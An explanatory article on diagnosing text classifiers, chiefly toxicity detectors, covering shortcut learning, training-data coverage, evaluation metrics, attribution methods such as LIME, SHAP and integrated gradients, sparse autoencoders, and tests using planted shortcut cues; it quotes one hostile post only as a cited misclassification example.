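# Diagnosing training-data coverage and model differences with feature-level explanations of text classifiers

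## Text classifiers, their training data and two kinds of explanation

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as toxic or not toxic, or positive or negative review. Developers usually judge a classifier by how often it gives the right label on texts held back from training. Feature-level explanations add scores for how much each word of a text, or each pattern inside the model, drives the decision.

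A toxicity classifier can do well on its own test set and still miss abuse that avoids insults and swearing. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments. Given one toxic and one harmless comment from the same collection, it ranked the toxic one higher about 96 times in 100. The figure fell to 64, where random guessing would give 50, on Twitter posts from the COVID-19 period, in which most of the hostility towards East Asia contained no open insults. For example, the classifier labelled the post "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china" as harmless.

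The platform, topic and vocabulary had changed along with the politeness of the wording. On a second set of pandemic posts, in which most of the abuse was open, the same classifier reached only 74. About ten points of the drop could therefore be due to the missing insults, though some of those may come from differences in what the two datasets count as hostile.

More recent systems have similar trouble. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) found that twelve detectors and language models caught an average of 76.8% of ordinary hateful posts, but 43.5% of calm, machine-written arguments for the same positions. Human annotators judged only 85% of a sample of the calm versions to be hateful, so part of the gap is probably due to text that people wouldn't flag either. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) reports that AutoMod, the chat filter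 of the streaming site Twitch, flagged 6.8% of the hateful examples in two collections of implicit hate.

### What a random test split can and cannot show

To train a classifier, a developer collects texts, has people label them, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of a text should matter, so the model can use any property that correlates with the label. Which properties correlate depends partly on how the developer collected the texts.

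The way texts are collected strongly affects the patterns in a dataset. Abuse is rare in ordinary conversation, so collectors often search for posts that contain known hateful words or touch on heated topics. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes this practice, as well as a Twitter dataset in which two authors wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote about 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could score well on that dataset by learning one person's phrasing. Harmless texts can also contain misleading patterns. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) showed that the benign comments in the Wikipedia toxicity data lean towards topics specific to the platform, so a classifier can learn to treat discussion of how Wikipedia is run as a sign that a comment is harmless.

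The usual test is to shuffle the collection, train on most of it and test on the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training texts, but not one that relies on a pattern found throughout the collection, because shuffling puts the pattern in both the training set and the test set. The prolific author's tweets, for example, end up in both.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with images. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. Shape, size and position each separated the two classes, so a test set made in the same way could not reveal which of them the network had learned. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the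 objects.

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) measured how much random splits overestimate performance on new data in seven language tasks. In all seven, models did better on the random split than on new samples from similar sources. The difference was modest for a classifier that sorted news headlines into five genres. Its error was 68% lower than that of random guessing on the random split, and 62% lower on headlines from the following year. In a task that asked whether two neighbouring words had changed places, the reduction was 81% on the random split and 45% on new samples. The new samples involved no deliberate change of subject or style, and any user would expect the model to work on them.

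### Distribution shift and shortcuts

In-distribution texts come from the same source as the training texts, and out-of-distribution texts come from a different one. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a comparison of toxicity classifiers across 17 languages, treats a benchmark as in-distribution for a classifier if the classifier's training data included the benchmark's training portion, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. This rule is easy to apply, but it depends only on where the texts came from and doesn't measure how much they differ from the training texts. For a classifier trained on today's tweets, tomorrow's tweets and letters from another century would both count as out-of-distribution.

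Distribution shift is any difference between the training texts and the texts the classifier later processes. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) distinguishes a change in the inputs, where people write about different topics or use different words, from a change in label frequency, where abuse becomes more or less common. Toxicity datasets also define the label differently. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko cite ambiguous class definitions as one reason classifiers transfer badly from one dataset to another. A classifier can score lower on a new dataset for this reason even if it learned its own dataset's definition correctly.

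The problem also occurs outside abuse detection. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on nine of a benchmark's ten subject domains and tested them on the tenth. The detectors fell well short of their in-distribution scores whichever domain was held out.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the texts of interest. In text, it is often a word or group of words. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) looks for rules that predict a label from certain words and work on texts like the training texts, but do worse on texts from other sources.

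Under this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) found in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* that at least 12% of the film reviews in IMDB, a standard sentiment dataset, contain a rating such as "3 / 10". A rating is excellent evidence of what the reviewer thought. Relying on it does no harm if every review the classifier will be used on contains one, but it is a defect if the classifier is meant for reviews without ratings. A list of influential words therefore isn't enough to identify shortcuts; someone also has to know, or measure, how the words relate to the labels in the texts of interest.

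### Three ways for training data to fail

Ebert and colleagues report that the comment "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" gets a toxicity probability of 0.85. The comment complains about disrespect, so the score is clearly wrong, but the score alone does not show which of at least three possible problems in training caused the error.

The classifier may rely on too few patterns. The training data then contain harmless comments about gay people, but the word "gay" occurs so much more often in toxic comments that the word alone raises the score. The data may instead contain few or no examples of a particular meaning. Perhaps hardly anyone in the collection objects to an insult against gay people, so the classifier could not learn to recognise such objections. The labels may also be wrong because annotators marked comments of this kind as toxic. The first problem calls for a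 better balance of toxic and harmless examples containing the word, the second for new texts that express the missing meaning, and the third for rechecking the existing labels. Adding texts labelled by the same annotators under the same instructions would probably make a labelling problem worse.

Wrong labels are also the hardest of these problems to detect from a test score, because the test labels usually contain the same mistakes. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) cites earlier findings that datasets of online abuse often treat tweets in African-American English as more hateful or offensive. A classifier that reproduces this bias scores higher on a test set with biased labels. An explanation might show that dialect words affect the classifier's decision, but people have to reread the tweets to establish that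 the labels were unfair.

Missing meanings need a measure, and the measure needs something to compare the training data with. Semantic coverage is the share of task-relevant meanings in a stated reference collection, the anchor set, that also occur in the training data:

semantic coverage = (relevant meanings found in both collections) ÷ (relevant meanings found in the anchor set)

If an anchor set contains 200 relevant meanings and the training data contain 150 of them, coverage is 75% and the other 50 are missing. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this type of measure, with patterns inside a language model as proxies for meanings. A pattern counts as covered if at least one training text activates it above a set threshold.

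This way of counting has two limits. It can detect a missing meaning only if the anchor set contains it, so if neither the anchor set nor the training data contains polite abuse, the gap won't lower the coverage score. Coverage also records only whether a meaning is present, not how often it occurs or with which labels. A meaning counts as covered even if it occurs in only three of forty thousand comments, or only in toxic ones. A classifier can therefore rely heavily on a few words even when its training data have good coverage.

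### Two things called features

The word "feature" has two senses in this field, and they give rise to two kinds of explanation.

An input feature is a readable part or property of the text, such as a word, the amount of punctuation, or a phrase like the rating "3 / 10" in a film review. An explanation based on input features gives each one an attribution, a number for how much that feature moved the classifier's output on one text.

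A neural network classifier turns a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before assigning a label. An internal feature is a direction or unit in those activations that responds to a recurring pattern in texts. For example, Nejadgholi and colleagues used a direction that represents explicit anti-Asian abuse, which they obtained by averaging the activations of posts they had chosen as examples. Researchers can also find internal features without choosing examples beforehand by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations.

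Which kind is more useful depends on the question. Anyone can read an input feature, but input features are closely tied to wording, so two posts that make the same accusation in different words may share none that matter. An internal feature can respond to both posts, but it doesn't come with a reliable name. Someone has to describe what the texts that activate it have in common, and that description may be wrong or too broad.

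Both kinds of explanation must be faithful to be useful for diagnosis. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model actually uses. Looking sensible to people is a separate property, usually called plausibility, and an explanation can have either property without the other. Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, describe a product review that a classifier correctly and confidently labelled negative. The explanation gave high scores to "back", "the", "anything" and "through", which have nothing to do with disappointment. When the researchers deleted some of the irrelevant words, the classifier changed its answer to positive, although the reviewer's complaints were still there. When they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review, the classifier labelled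 it negative. A reader might have blamed the implausible explanation on the explanation method, but the edits suggest that it was faithful. An explanation that picked out the complaints would have been more reassuring, but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

### Accuracy, AUC and AUPRC

Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the right label. It can be very misleading when one label is rare. Ebert and colleagues trained classifiers on IMDB reviews and on Wikipedia comments, and both reached 93% accuracy. Half of the reviews are positive, so a classifier that gave every review the same label would score 50%. Only about 10% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would score about 90% without detecting any toxic ones.

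Most classifiers first produce a score, then turn it into a label with a threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank the texts, independent of any threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive text (here, a toxic one) gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The toxic text scores higher in five of the six possible toxic-harmless pairs, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

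AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. F1, another common measure, is the harmonic mean of the two at one chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. In the example, precision is 1 when the classifier has found the first toxic text and 2/3 when it has found the second. Averaging these values is a standard way to compute the area, and it again gives 0.83.

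Replacing each harmless text with ten that have the same score leaves AUC at 0.83, because the toxic text still scores higher in five sixths of the pairs. But ten harmless texts now rank between the two toxic ones, so precision at the second toxic text falls to 2/12 and AUPRC falls to 0.58.

AUC does not depend on how common the positive label is, so the Wikipedia classifier's fall from 0.96 to 0.64 is not due to the different shares of abusive texts in the two test sets (9% and 19%). AUPRC is closer to what a moderator experiences when abuse is rare. Li and colleagues use it for toxicity detection because it needs no fixed threshold and, in their view, is robust to class imbalance. It is robust in the sense that many easy harmless texts cannot inflate it as they inflate accuracy. However, its value still changes with the share of positives, so AUPRC figures from test sets with different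 shares are hard to compare.

A classifier can rank texts well and still have low precision. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that hate-speech detectors rank tweets well enough to help human reviewers decide what to read first. But among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were profane or aggressive without attacking a protected group.

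### Three diagnostic questions

None of these measures shows why a classifier made an error. Feature-level explanations can help answer three questions about a classifier, each of which requires different material.

To find out which features a model relies on, a developer computes attributions for many texts and looks for features that recur, since a single text may be untypical. Finding what the training data lack requires an anchor set, because a meaning that never occurs in the training texts cannot receive a score when attributions are computed on them. To find out how two models differ, the developer needs explanations of both on the same texts, in terms of features that mean the same thing for each. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because two classifiers with the same accuracy may use different rules. For example, if stars and moons always appear in different positions, a network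 that sorts them by position can match one that sorts them by shape until the objects are moved.

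## How explanation scores are computed and summarised over a dataset

To score a word, an attribution method compares the classifier's output on a text with its output on versions of the text that lack the word. Methods differ in which versions they use and in how they combine the results. A made-up toxicity classifier that knows only two words is small enough to check by hand:

logit = −2 + 3a + b + ab

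Here a is 1 if the text contains "idiot" and 0 if it doesn't, and b is defined the same way for "women". A logit is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the text is toxic. The last term is an interaction, which adds a point only when both words occur.

| Words present | Logit | Probability of toxic |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 12% |
| "women" only | −1 | 27% |
| "idiot" only | 1 | 73% |
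| both | 3 | 95% |

A text with both words scores 5 points higher than a text with neither, and the methods below divide those points between the two words in different ways.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method removes a word and records how far the output falls:

deletion score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

where f is the classifier's output and x is the text. A text of n words needs n + 1 runs of the classifier and no access to its internals. In the example, removing "idiot" takes the logit from 3 to −1, a score of 4. Removing "women" takes it from 3 to 1, a score of 2. The two scores sum to 6 rather than 5, because each deletion also removes the interaction, which therefore counts twice.

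Deletion can also give too little credit. Suppose a comment contains two insults and either one is enough for the classifier's maximum score. Deleting only one leaves that score unchanged, so both insults get an explanation score of zero.

The scores also depend on the output scale. Measured in probability, the deletion scores are 0.68 for "idiot" and 0.22 for "women", so "idiot" looks three times as important instead of twice. Attributions computed on logits are therefore not comparable with those computed on probabilities.

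Removing a word can mean cutting it out, replacing it with a placeholder, or setting its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) to zero. Each of these edits may affect the classifier's output differently. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) uses the zeroed embedding to define what it calls occlusion saliency.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes many words at once and fits a simple model to the results. It has four steps:

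1. Create several thousand versions of the text, each with a random subset of its words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every version.
3. Give each version a weight π that is larger the closer the version is to the original text.
4. Fit a linear model g with at most K words to the classifier's outputs, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

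over the sampled versions z, where g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ and each zᵢ records whether word i is still there. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. Its reference point is a text with words missing, and it assumes that a straight-line model describes the classifier well enough near the original.

In the two-word example, suppose the sample contains all four versions equally often. If all four have the same weight, the fitted scores are 3.5 for "idiot" and 1.5 for "women". If the full text has weight 1, the one-word versions 0.5 each and the empty text 0.1, the scores become 3.8 and 1.8. If the empty text has no weight, they become 4 and 2, the same as the deletion scores. The scores therefore depend partly on the weighting rule. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's rule is a heuristic with no deeper justification.

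The limit K keeps explanations short, but a word can be missing from an explanation because K other words came first. Random sampling also adds some noise, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook. The LIME paper points out that LIME's fit can be checked on the sampled versions, which at least shows when a linear model is a poor description.

Even a rough explanation can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. High-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class.

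### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In a text, a word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over every order in which the words could be added. In the example, "idiot" adds 3 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes after "women", so its Shapley value is 3.5. "Women" adds 1 point if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5. The values sum to 5, the difference in score between the full text and the empty one, because every order starts at the empty text and ends at the full one.

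For a text whose n words form the set N, the value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S of N that don't contain word i, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Lundberg and Lee call attributions of this kind SHAP. They prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and the starting value must sum to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when a change to the model raises or preserves its contribution in every context. These conditions determine the scores for a given v, but not which v to use.

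The exact formula needs 2ⁿ outputs, over a billion for 30 words. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets the same values from a LIME-style regression. A version that keeps k of the n words, with k between 1 and n − 1, gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words. The empty and full texts get infinite weight, so the fit must match them exactly. In the example, this fixes the starting value at −2 and the sum of the scores at 5. The one-word texts suggest scores of 3 and 1, and the regression splits the remaining point equally.

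For long texts, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the possible versions of the text, so its result is an estimate that varies from run to run. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used 2,048 versions plus two for each unit of text, or 2,648 for a text of 300 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses the inside of the network. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes as one input number changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a baseline input x̄ to the actual input x and accumulate the gradients on the way:

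IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For text, the inputs are embeddings, and the baseline can be all zeros or the embedding of an "unknown word" token. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the line. Zafar and colleagues used 300 steps.

In the example, the line runs from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1, so a and b both equal α at every point. The gradient for "idiot" is 3 + b, or 3 + α, which averages 3.5 along the line. The gradient for "women" is 1 + a, or 1 + α, which averages 1.5. These averages match the Shapley values and sum to 5.

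The match depends on how the classifier behaves between real texts. If the interaction were a²b instead of ab, the four outputs in the table and the Shapley values would stay the same, since a is only 0 or 1 in a real text. But integrated gradients would give "idiot" 3.67 and "women" 1.33, because the method also uses gradients at intermediate points on the line. No text corresponds to half of "idiot", so using the method means assuming that the network's behaviour at such points is informative about real words.

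The scores always sum to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that scores averaged over several random baselines sum to the output minus the mean baseline output. Completeness makes the size of a score easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the baseline was sensible.

### What counts as a missing word

SHAP originally defines v(S) as the classifier's average output over texts that contain the words in S. Under this definition, a word can get a score just because it occurs with words the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier uses only "idiot", but "you" occurs in the data only alongside "idiot". Texts containing "you" then have a higher average output, so "you" gets a positive score even though the classifier doesn't use it.

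Implementations usually avoid this by treating the words as independent and filling the gaps with a fixed reference. A word that the classifier ignores then gets a score of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP's correctness depends on this choice. But the reference for a text classifier is often a placeholder token, and a comment in which half the words are placeholders is unlike anything in the training data.

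Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study the resulting distortion, known as missingness bias. They compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. If a classifier labels 10% of intact comments as toxic and 30% of masked ones, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.15. This measure needs some care for toxicity because some change in the class frequencies is legitimate, since a comment should become harmless when a mask covers its only insult.

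Their remedy is a linear correction of the model's outputs, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. It reduced the bias on medical images, tables and exam questions. However, they show improved LIME and SHAP scores only for brain scans, so it is less clear how much the correction helps with word scores.

The same problem seems to occur in sentiment classification. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP scores for function words such as "the" and "of" tended to be positive. Masking these words made sentences ungrammatical, and the classifier rated ungrammatical sentences as more negative. A positive score for "the" may therefore reflect the grammatical error caused by removing it. Other biases of attribution methods can be detected only on classifiers whose shortcuts are known in advance.

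### Sparse autoencoders

The scores described so far apply to words. To score internal features, a researcher must first find them in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds them by learning to rebuild activations from a small number of parts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the common design.

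The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list z of feature activations, usually much longer than h. The decoder rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = b + Dz

where each column of D is the direction of one feature and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Ω(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice of Ω is the sum of the absolute activations, which also makes them too small. Another design has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

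Sparsity makes the features potentially readable. Without it, the network could spread each pattern over hundreds of units and still rebuild h perfectly. When only a few units can be active per input, the network can rebuild h more accurately by giving recurring patterns their own units. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that these are the patterns a researcher is looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which an SAE that kept 20 activations per input recovered 98.4% of the features, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%.

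Researchers usually describe an SAE feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. If the top texts all insult women, "insults against women" is a reasonable guess, but it may be too narrow. The feature might respond to any insult, or to any hostile sentence about a group, and insults against women might be at the top only because the collection contains so many of them.

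Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a description as a hypothesis, and a label as weak evidence if only selected top examples support it. A better test uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The hardest and most informative cases are near misses, such as insults against men or polite sentences about women. Even then, an inactive feature doesn't prove that a meaning is absent from the text, because the meaning may be split over several features, or a more specialised feature may represent part of it instead.

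### Contributions to a probe's score

Once an SAE supplies the features, a linear probe can use them to classify texts. A language model produces activations for every token, so the developer first reduces each feature to one value per text, for example its mean or maximum. The probe's score is then

score = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ

and the contribution of feature j is its activation times its weight, zⱼwⱼ. Suppose an "insult" feature has activation 0.8 and weight 2.5, and a "quoted speech" feature has activation 0.5 and weight −1.2. They contribute 2.0 and −0.6. With w₀ = −1 and no other active features, the score is 0.4.

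This calculation is exact. The probe has no interactions, so deletion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give zⱼwⱼ if the baseline is an inactive feature. Changing the baseline changes the scores. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the contribution as wⱼ(zⱼ − mean of zⱼ), which compares the text with an average one. If the insult feature has a mean activation of 0.3, its contribution for a text without insults is −0.75 instead of zero.

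Contributions explain the probe's score, but they are not a causal test of the underlying language model, which was trained to predict text and may never use a feature the way the probe does. The probe also cannot detect anything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

To test the language model itself, a researcher has to change the feature and observe how the model's output changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the edit h′ = h + D(z′ − z), which replaces the feature activations z with z′ but keeps the part of h that the SAE couldn't reconstruct, so that the measured effect doesn't include the reconstruction error. An edit that changes the output can still mislead, because it may do so through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

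### Averaging scores over many texts

Word scores and probe contributions describe one text at a time. Averaging is the obvious way to summarise them over a dataset, but there are several averages to choose from.

A signed mean shows which label a feature favours, but it can hide a strong effect when positive and negative scores cancel out. If "gay" scores +1.5 in half the comments that contain it and −1.5 in the other half, its signed mean is zero. The mean of the absolute values is 1.5, which shows that the word matters but not in which direction. Looking at both means, or the whole spread of scores, avoids this problem.

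Another choice is whether to average over all texts or only over those that contain the feature. Suppose "idiot" occurs in 20 of 10,000 comments with a mean score of 3.5, while "women" occurs in 1,000 with a mean score of 0.4. "Idiot" is almost nine times as strong when it occurs, but over the whole dataset the scores for "women" add up to 400 and those for "idiot" to 70. The first comparison is more useful for predicting what one word will do to a comment, and the second for finding which words affect the most decisions.

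Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, try to separate a word's strength from its frequency. For each predicted label, they add up the attention a word receives and divide by the word's frequency in the training data plus a constant. The division lowers the rank of punctuation and function words, and the constant keeps very rare words from dominating. Attention weights show how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text, but they have no sign and don't measure a change in output, so they are weaker evidence than the scores above. The same division works for any attribution.

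An average also hides the context in which a word appears. In *Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models*, Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues (2022) plotted every SHAP score for a chosen word and listed the sentences around it. In a film-review classifier, "women" mostly pushed the prediction towards a negative label, even in sentences that weren't negative. The researchers then replaced "people" with "women" in a short neutral sentence, and the label changed from positive to negative. They tested only one sentence this way, but the test shows the word's effect on the label more directly than the plot does.

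### Grouping synonyms and clustering texts

Ranking single words understates the importance of ideas that people express in many ways. If a classifier reacts to "idiot", "moron", "fool" and a dozen misspellings, each may rank below one common word even though together they matter more. Adding up the scores of related words within each text before averaging over texts shows the group's combined importance, but someone has to decide which words belong together. Shi and colleagues built a network that learns the groups during training. In their example of sports news, the words could form groups for roles ("player", "coach"), games and leagues. This approach requires a special network, so it can't explain an existing classifier.

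Ebert and colleagues group texts instead of words. They record the five highest-scoring tokens in each text, turn each record into a vector with one position per vocabulary item, and cluster the vectors. Texts fall into the same cluster if the same words most influenced their labels, even if their subjects differ.

The researchers applied this clustering to 2,500 film reviews that their classifier had labelled negative. Four of the five clusters centred on words such as "terrible" and "boring". In the fifth, the top tokens were almost all digits and slashes, from ratings such as "3 / 10". About 98% of the reviews in that cluster contained a rating, but it included only half of the reviews with ratings. Clustering therefore worked well for discovering the pattern but poorly for counting the reviews that had it. The vectors also ignore word order, so clustering can't find patterns that depend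 on it.

Ebert and colleagues also checked whether averaged scores identify words that really affect the classifier. They took the ten tokens with the highest mean scores in toxic Wikipedia comments and inserted them one at a time into harmless comments. This raised the probability of toxicity by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 31 for tokens chosen for their statistical association with the toxic label. Masking the high-scoring tokens in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34 points, compared with 22 for the statistically chosen tokens. The averaged scores therefore provided information that simple counts of words and labels did not.

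### Testing rules with ExSum

People often draw general conclusions from a few explanations, such as "the classifier relies on strongly positive words", and these can be badly wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a film-review sentence in which "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02. Only 3.1% of words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more, although a reader might infer from this example that they generally do. Such words make up 1.6% of the words in the data.

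ExSum, short for explanation summary, makes such conclusions testable. A rule has two parts: a condition that selects words, and a range in which their scores should fall. Three measures describe its quality:

- Coverage is the share of words to which the rule applies, with every text counting equally.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range.
- Sharpness is one minus the chance that a randomly chosen word's score falls in that range.

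Sharpness is necessary because a wide enough range is always valid. The rule about "memorable" has a sharpness of 99.8% but is almost always wrong. Widening its range to [−0.01, 1] raises validity to 90.4% but lowers sharpness to 28.6%. The widened rule means little more than that positive words rarely have negative scores.

A set of nine rules, built from 300 sentences and tested on another 1,910, covered every word and was valid 89.4% of the time, with a sharpness of 26.2%. The ranges are so wide that a random score would fall inside them about three quarters of the time. The best rule concerned strongly negative adjectives, which nearly always had clearly negative scores. Function words were less predictable than expected. Only 64% of their scores were between −0.05 and 0.05, so they had a noticeable effect more than a third of the time.

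Reading more explanations didn't help much. With ten explanations, only one of the procedures the researchers tried produced a rule that was valid more than 80% of the time, and that rule was about function words. A developer should therefore test any general claim about a classifier on texts that weren't used to form the claim. This test checks whether the scores follow a pattern, but if the scores are unfaithful, a valid rule will be unfaithful too.

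### Scoring sentences instead of words

Some of the inconsistency may come from using words as the unit of explanation. A sentence keeps its words in context, and a text has far fewer sentences than words. Zafar and colleagues compared the two units on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using four models for each dataset.

Researchers ran SHAP ten times on the same text and model and compared the top quarter of the ranking from each run. Sentence rankings agreed more than token rankings in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 12 to 67 percentage points. The gain came from removing whole sentences during the calculation. Sentence scores made by adding up token scores were often less stable than the token scores.

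The two calculations can also differ even without sampling noise. For example, a classifier might add one point only if three particular words are all present, two in one sentence and one in another. Adding up the words' Shapley values gives the first sentence 2/3 and the second 1/3, while treating each sentence as a single unit gives each sentence 1/2.

Sentence scores also agreed more than token scores between two copies of a model trained from different random starting values, but only in eight of the twelve combinations. On the Wikipedia articles, token scores agreed more for all four models.

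A further test compared explanations from a trained model with those from a partly randomised one. The two should differ, so less overlap is better. With SHAP, sentence rankings overlapped less than token rankings in ten of twelve combinations, but with integrated gradients, sentences did worse than tokens. The SHAP result may be partly due to there being far fewer sentences than tokens. Two random picks of two sentences out of eight have none in common 54% of the time, while two random picks of a quarter of several hundred tokens almost always overlap.

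It is also unclear whether highlighted sentences help people much more than highlighted words. Crowdworkers classified film reviews correctly 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words. On the Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 65% and 61%. The difference between sentences and words was not statistically significant at the study's threshold on either dataset.

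Sentences are often too coarse for finding shortcuts. A high score for "A dull film, 3 / 10" doesn't show whether the classifier used the opinion or the rating. Later work also suggests that stable scores aren't necessarily faithful. The missingness bias that Sridhar and colleagues describe is systematic, so repeating the calculation would reproduce it. Masking whole sentences doesn't avoid this bias, because the classifier still has to classify texts full of placeholders.

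## Testing explanation methods on classifiers with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary classifier relies on, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising explanation is correct. Researchers therefore train a classifier on data in which they have planted a shortcut. They then know which feature should get a high score and can check whether an explanation method gives it one.

### How a planted-shortcut test works

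*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure of this kind for text. Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrate it with sentences from film reviews in a blog post of the same name. The researchers added two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to the vocabulary of BERT, a widely used language model, and inserted them at random places in some of the training sentences. They labelled a sentence containing both words negative if "zeroa" came first and positive if "onea" did, so "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" was labelled negative. Sentences with only one of the words kept their original labels, so neither word was informative by itself.

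The next step is to test the classifier's behaviour to confirm that it uses the cue. On new sentences labelled by the order rule, the classifier was right 100% of the time. A second classifier of the same design, trained only on the original sentences, was right half the time, which shows that nothing else in the new sentences gave the label away. The first classifier had therefore learned the rule. On ordinary test texts, classifiers trained with planted cues lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average, so a normal test would not have revealed the shortcut.

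Only then do the researchers compute explanations and check whether the planted words rank at the top.

The classifier trained without the cue has another use, which is easy to leave out. If a method also gives "zeroa" a high score in that classifier, it may be reacting to an unusual word and not to reliance on a shortcut. Bastings and colleagues used the clean classifier to verify the shortcut, but they evaluated the explanation methods only on classifiers that had learned it. A full test needs explanations from both classifiers, on inputs with and without the cue:

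| Classifier | Input | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|---|
| trained with the cue | contains the cue | whether the method finds a cue that the researcher knows about |
| trained without the cue | contains the cue | whether the method raises a false alarm |
| trained with the cue | lacks the cue | whether anything looks wrong when the cue is out of sight |
| trained without the cue | lacks the cue | what a normal explanation looks like |

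### Known and unknown cues in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made all of these comparisons in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but only on images. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

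To measure reliance, they took images that the classifier had not assigned to that class, added the cue, and counted how many switched:

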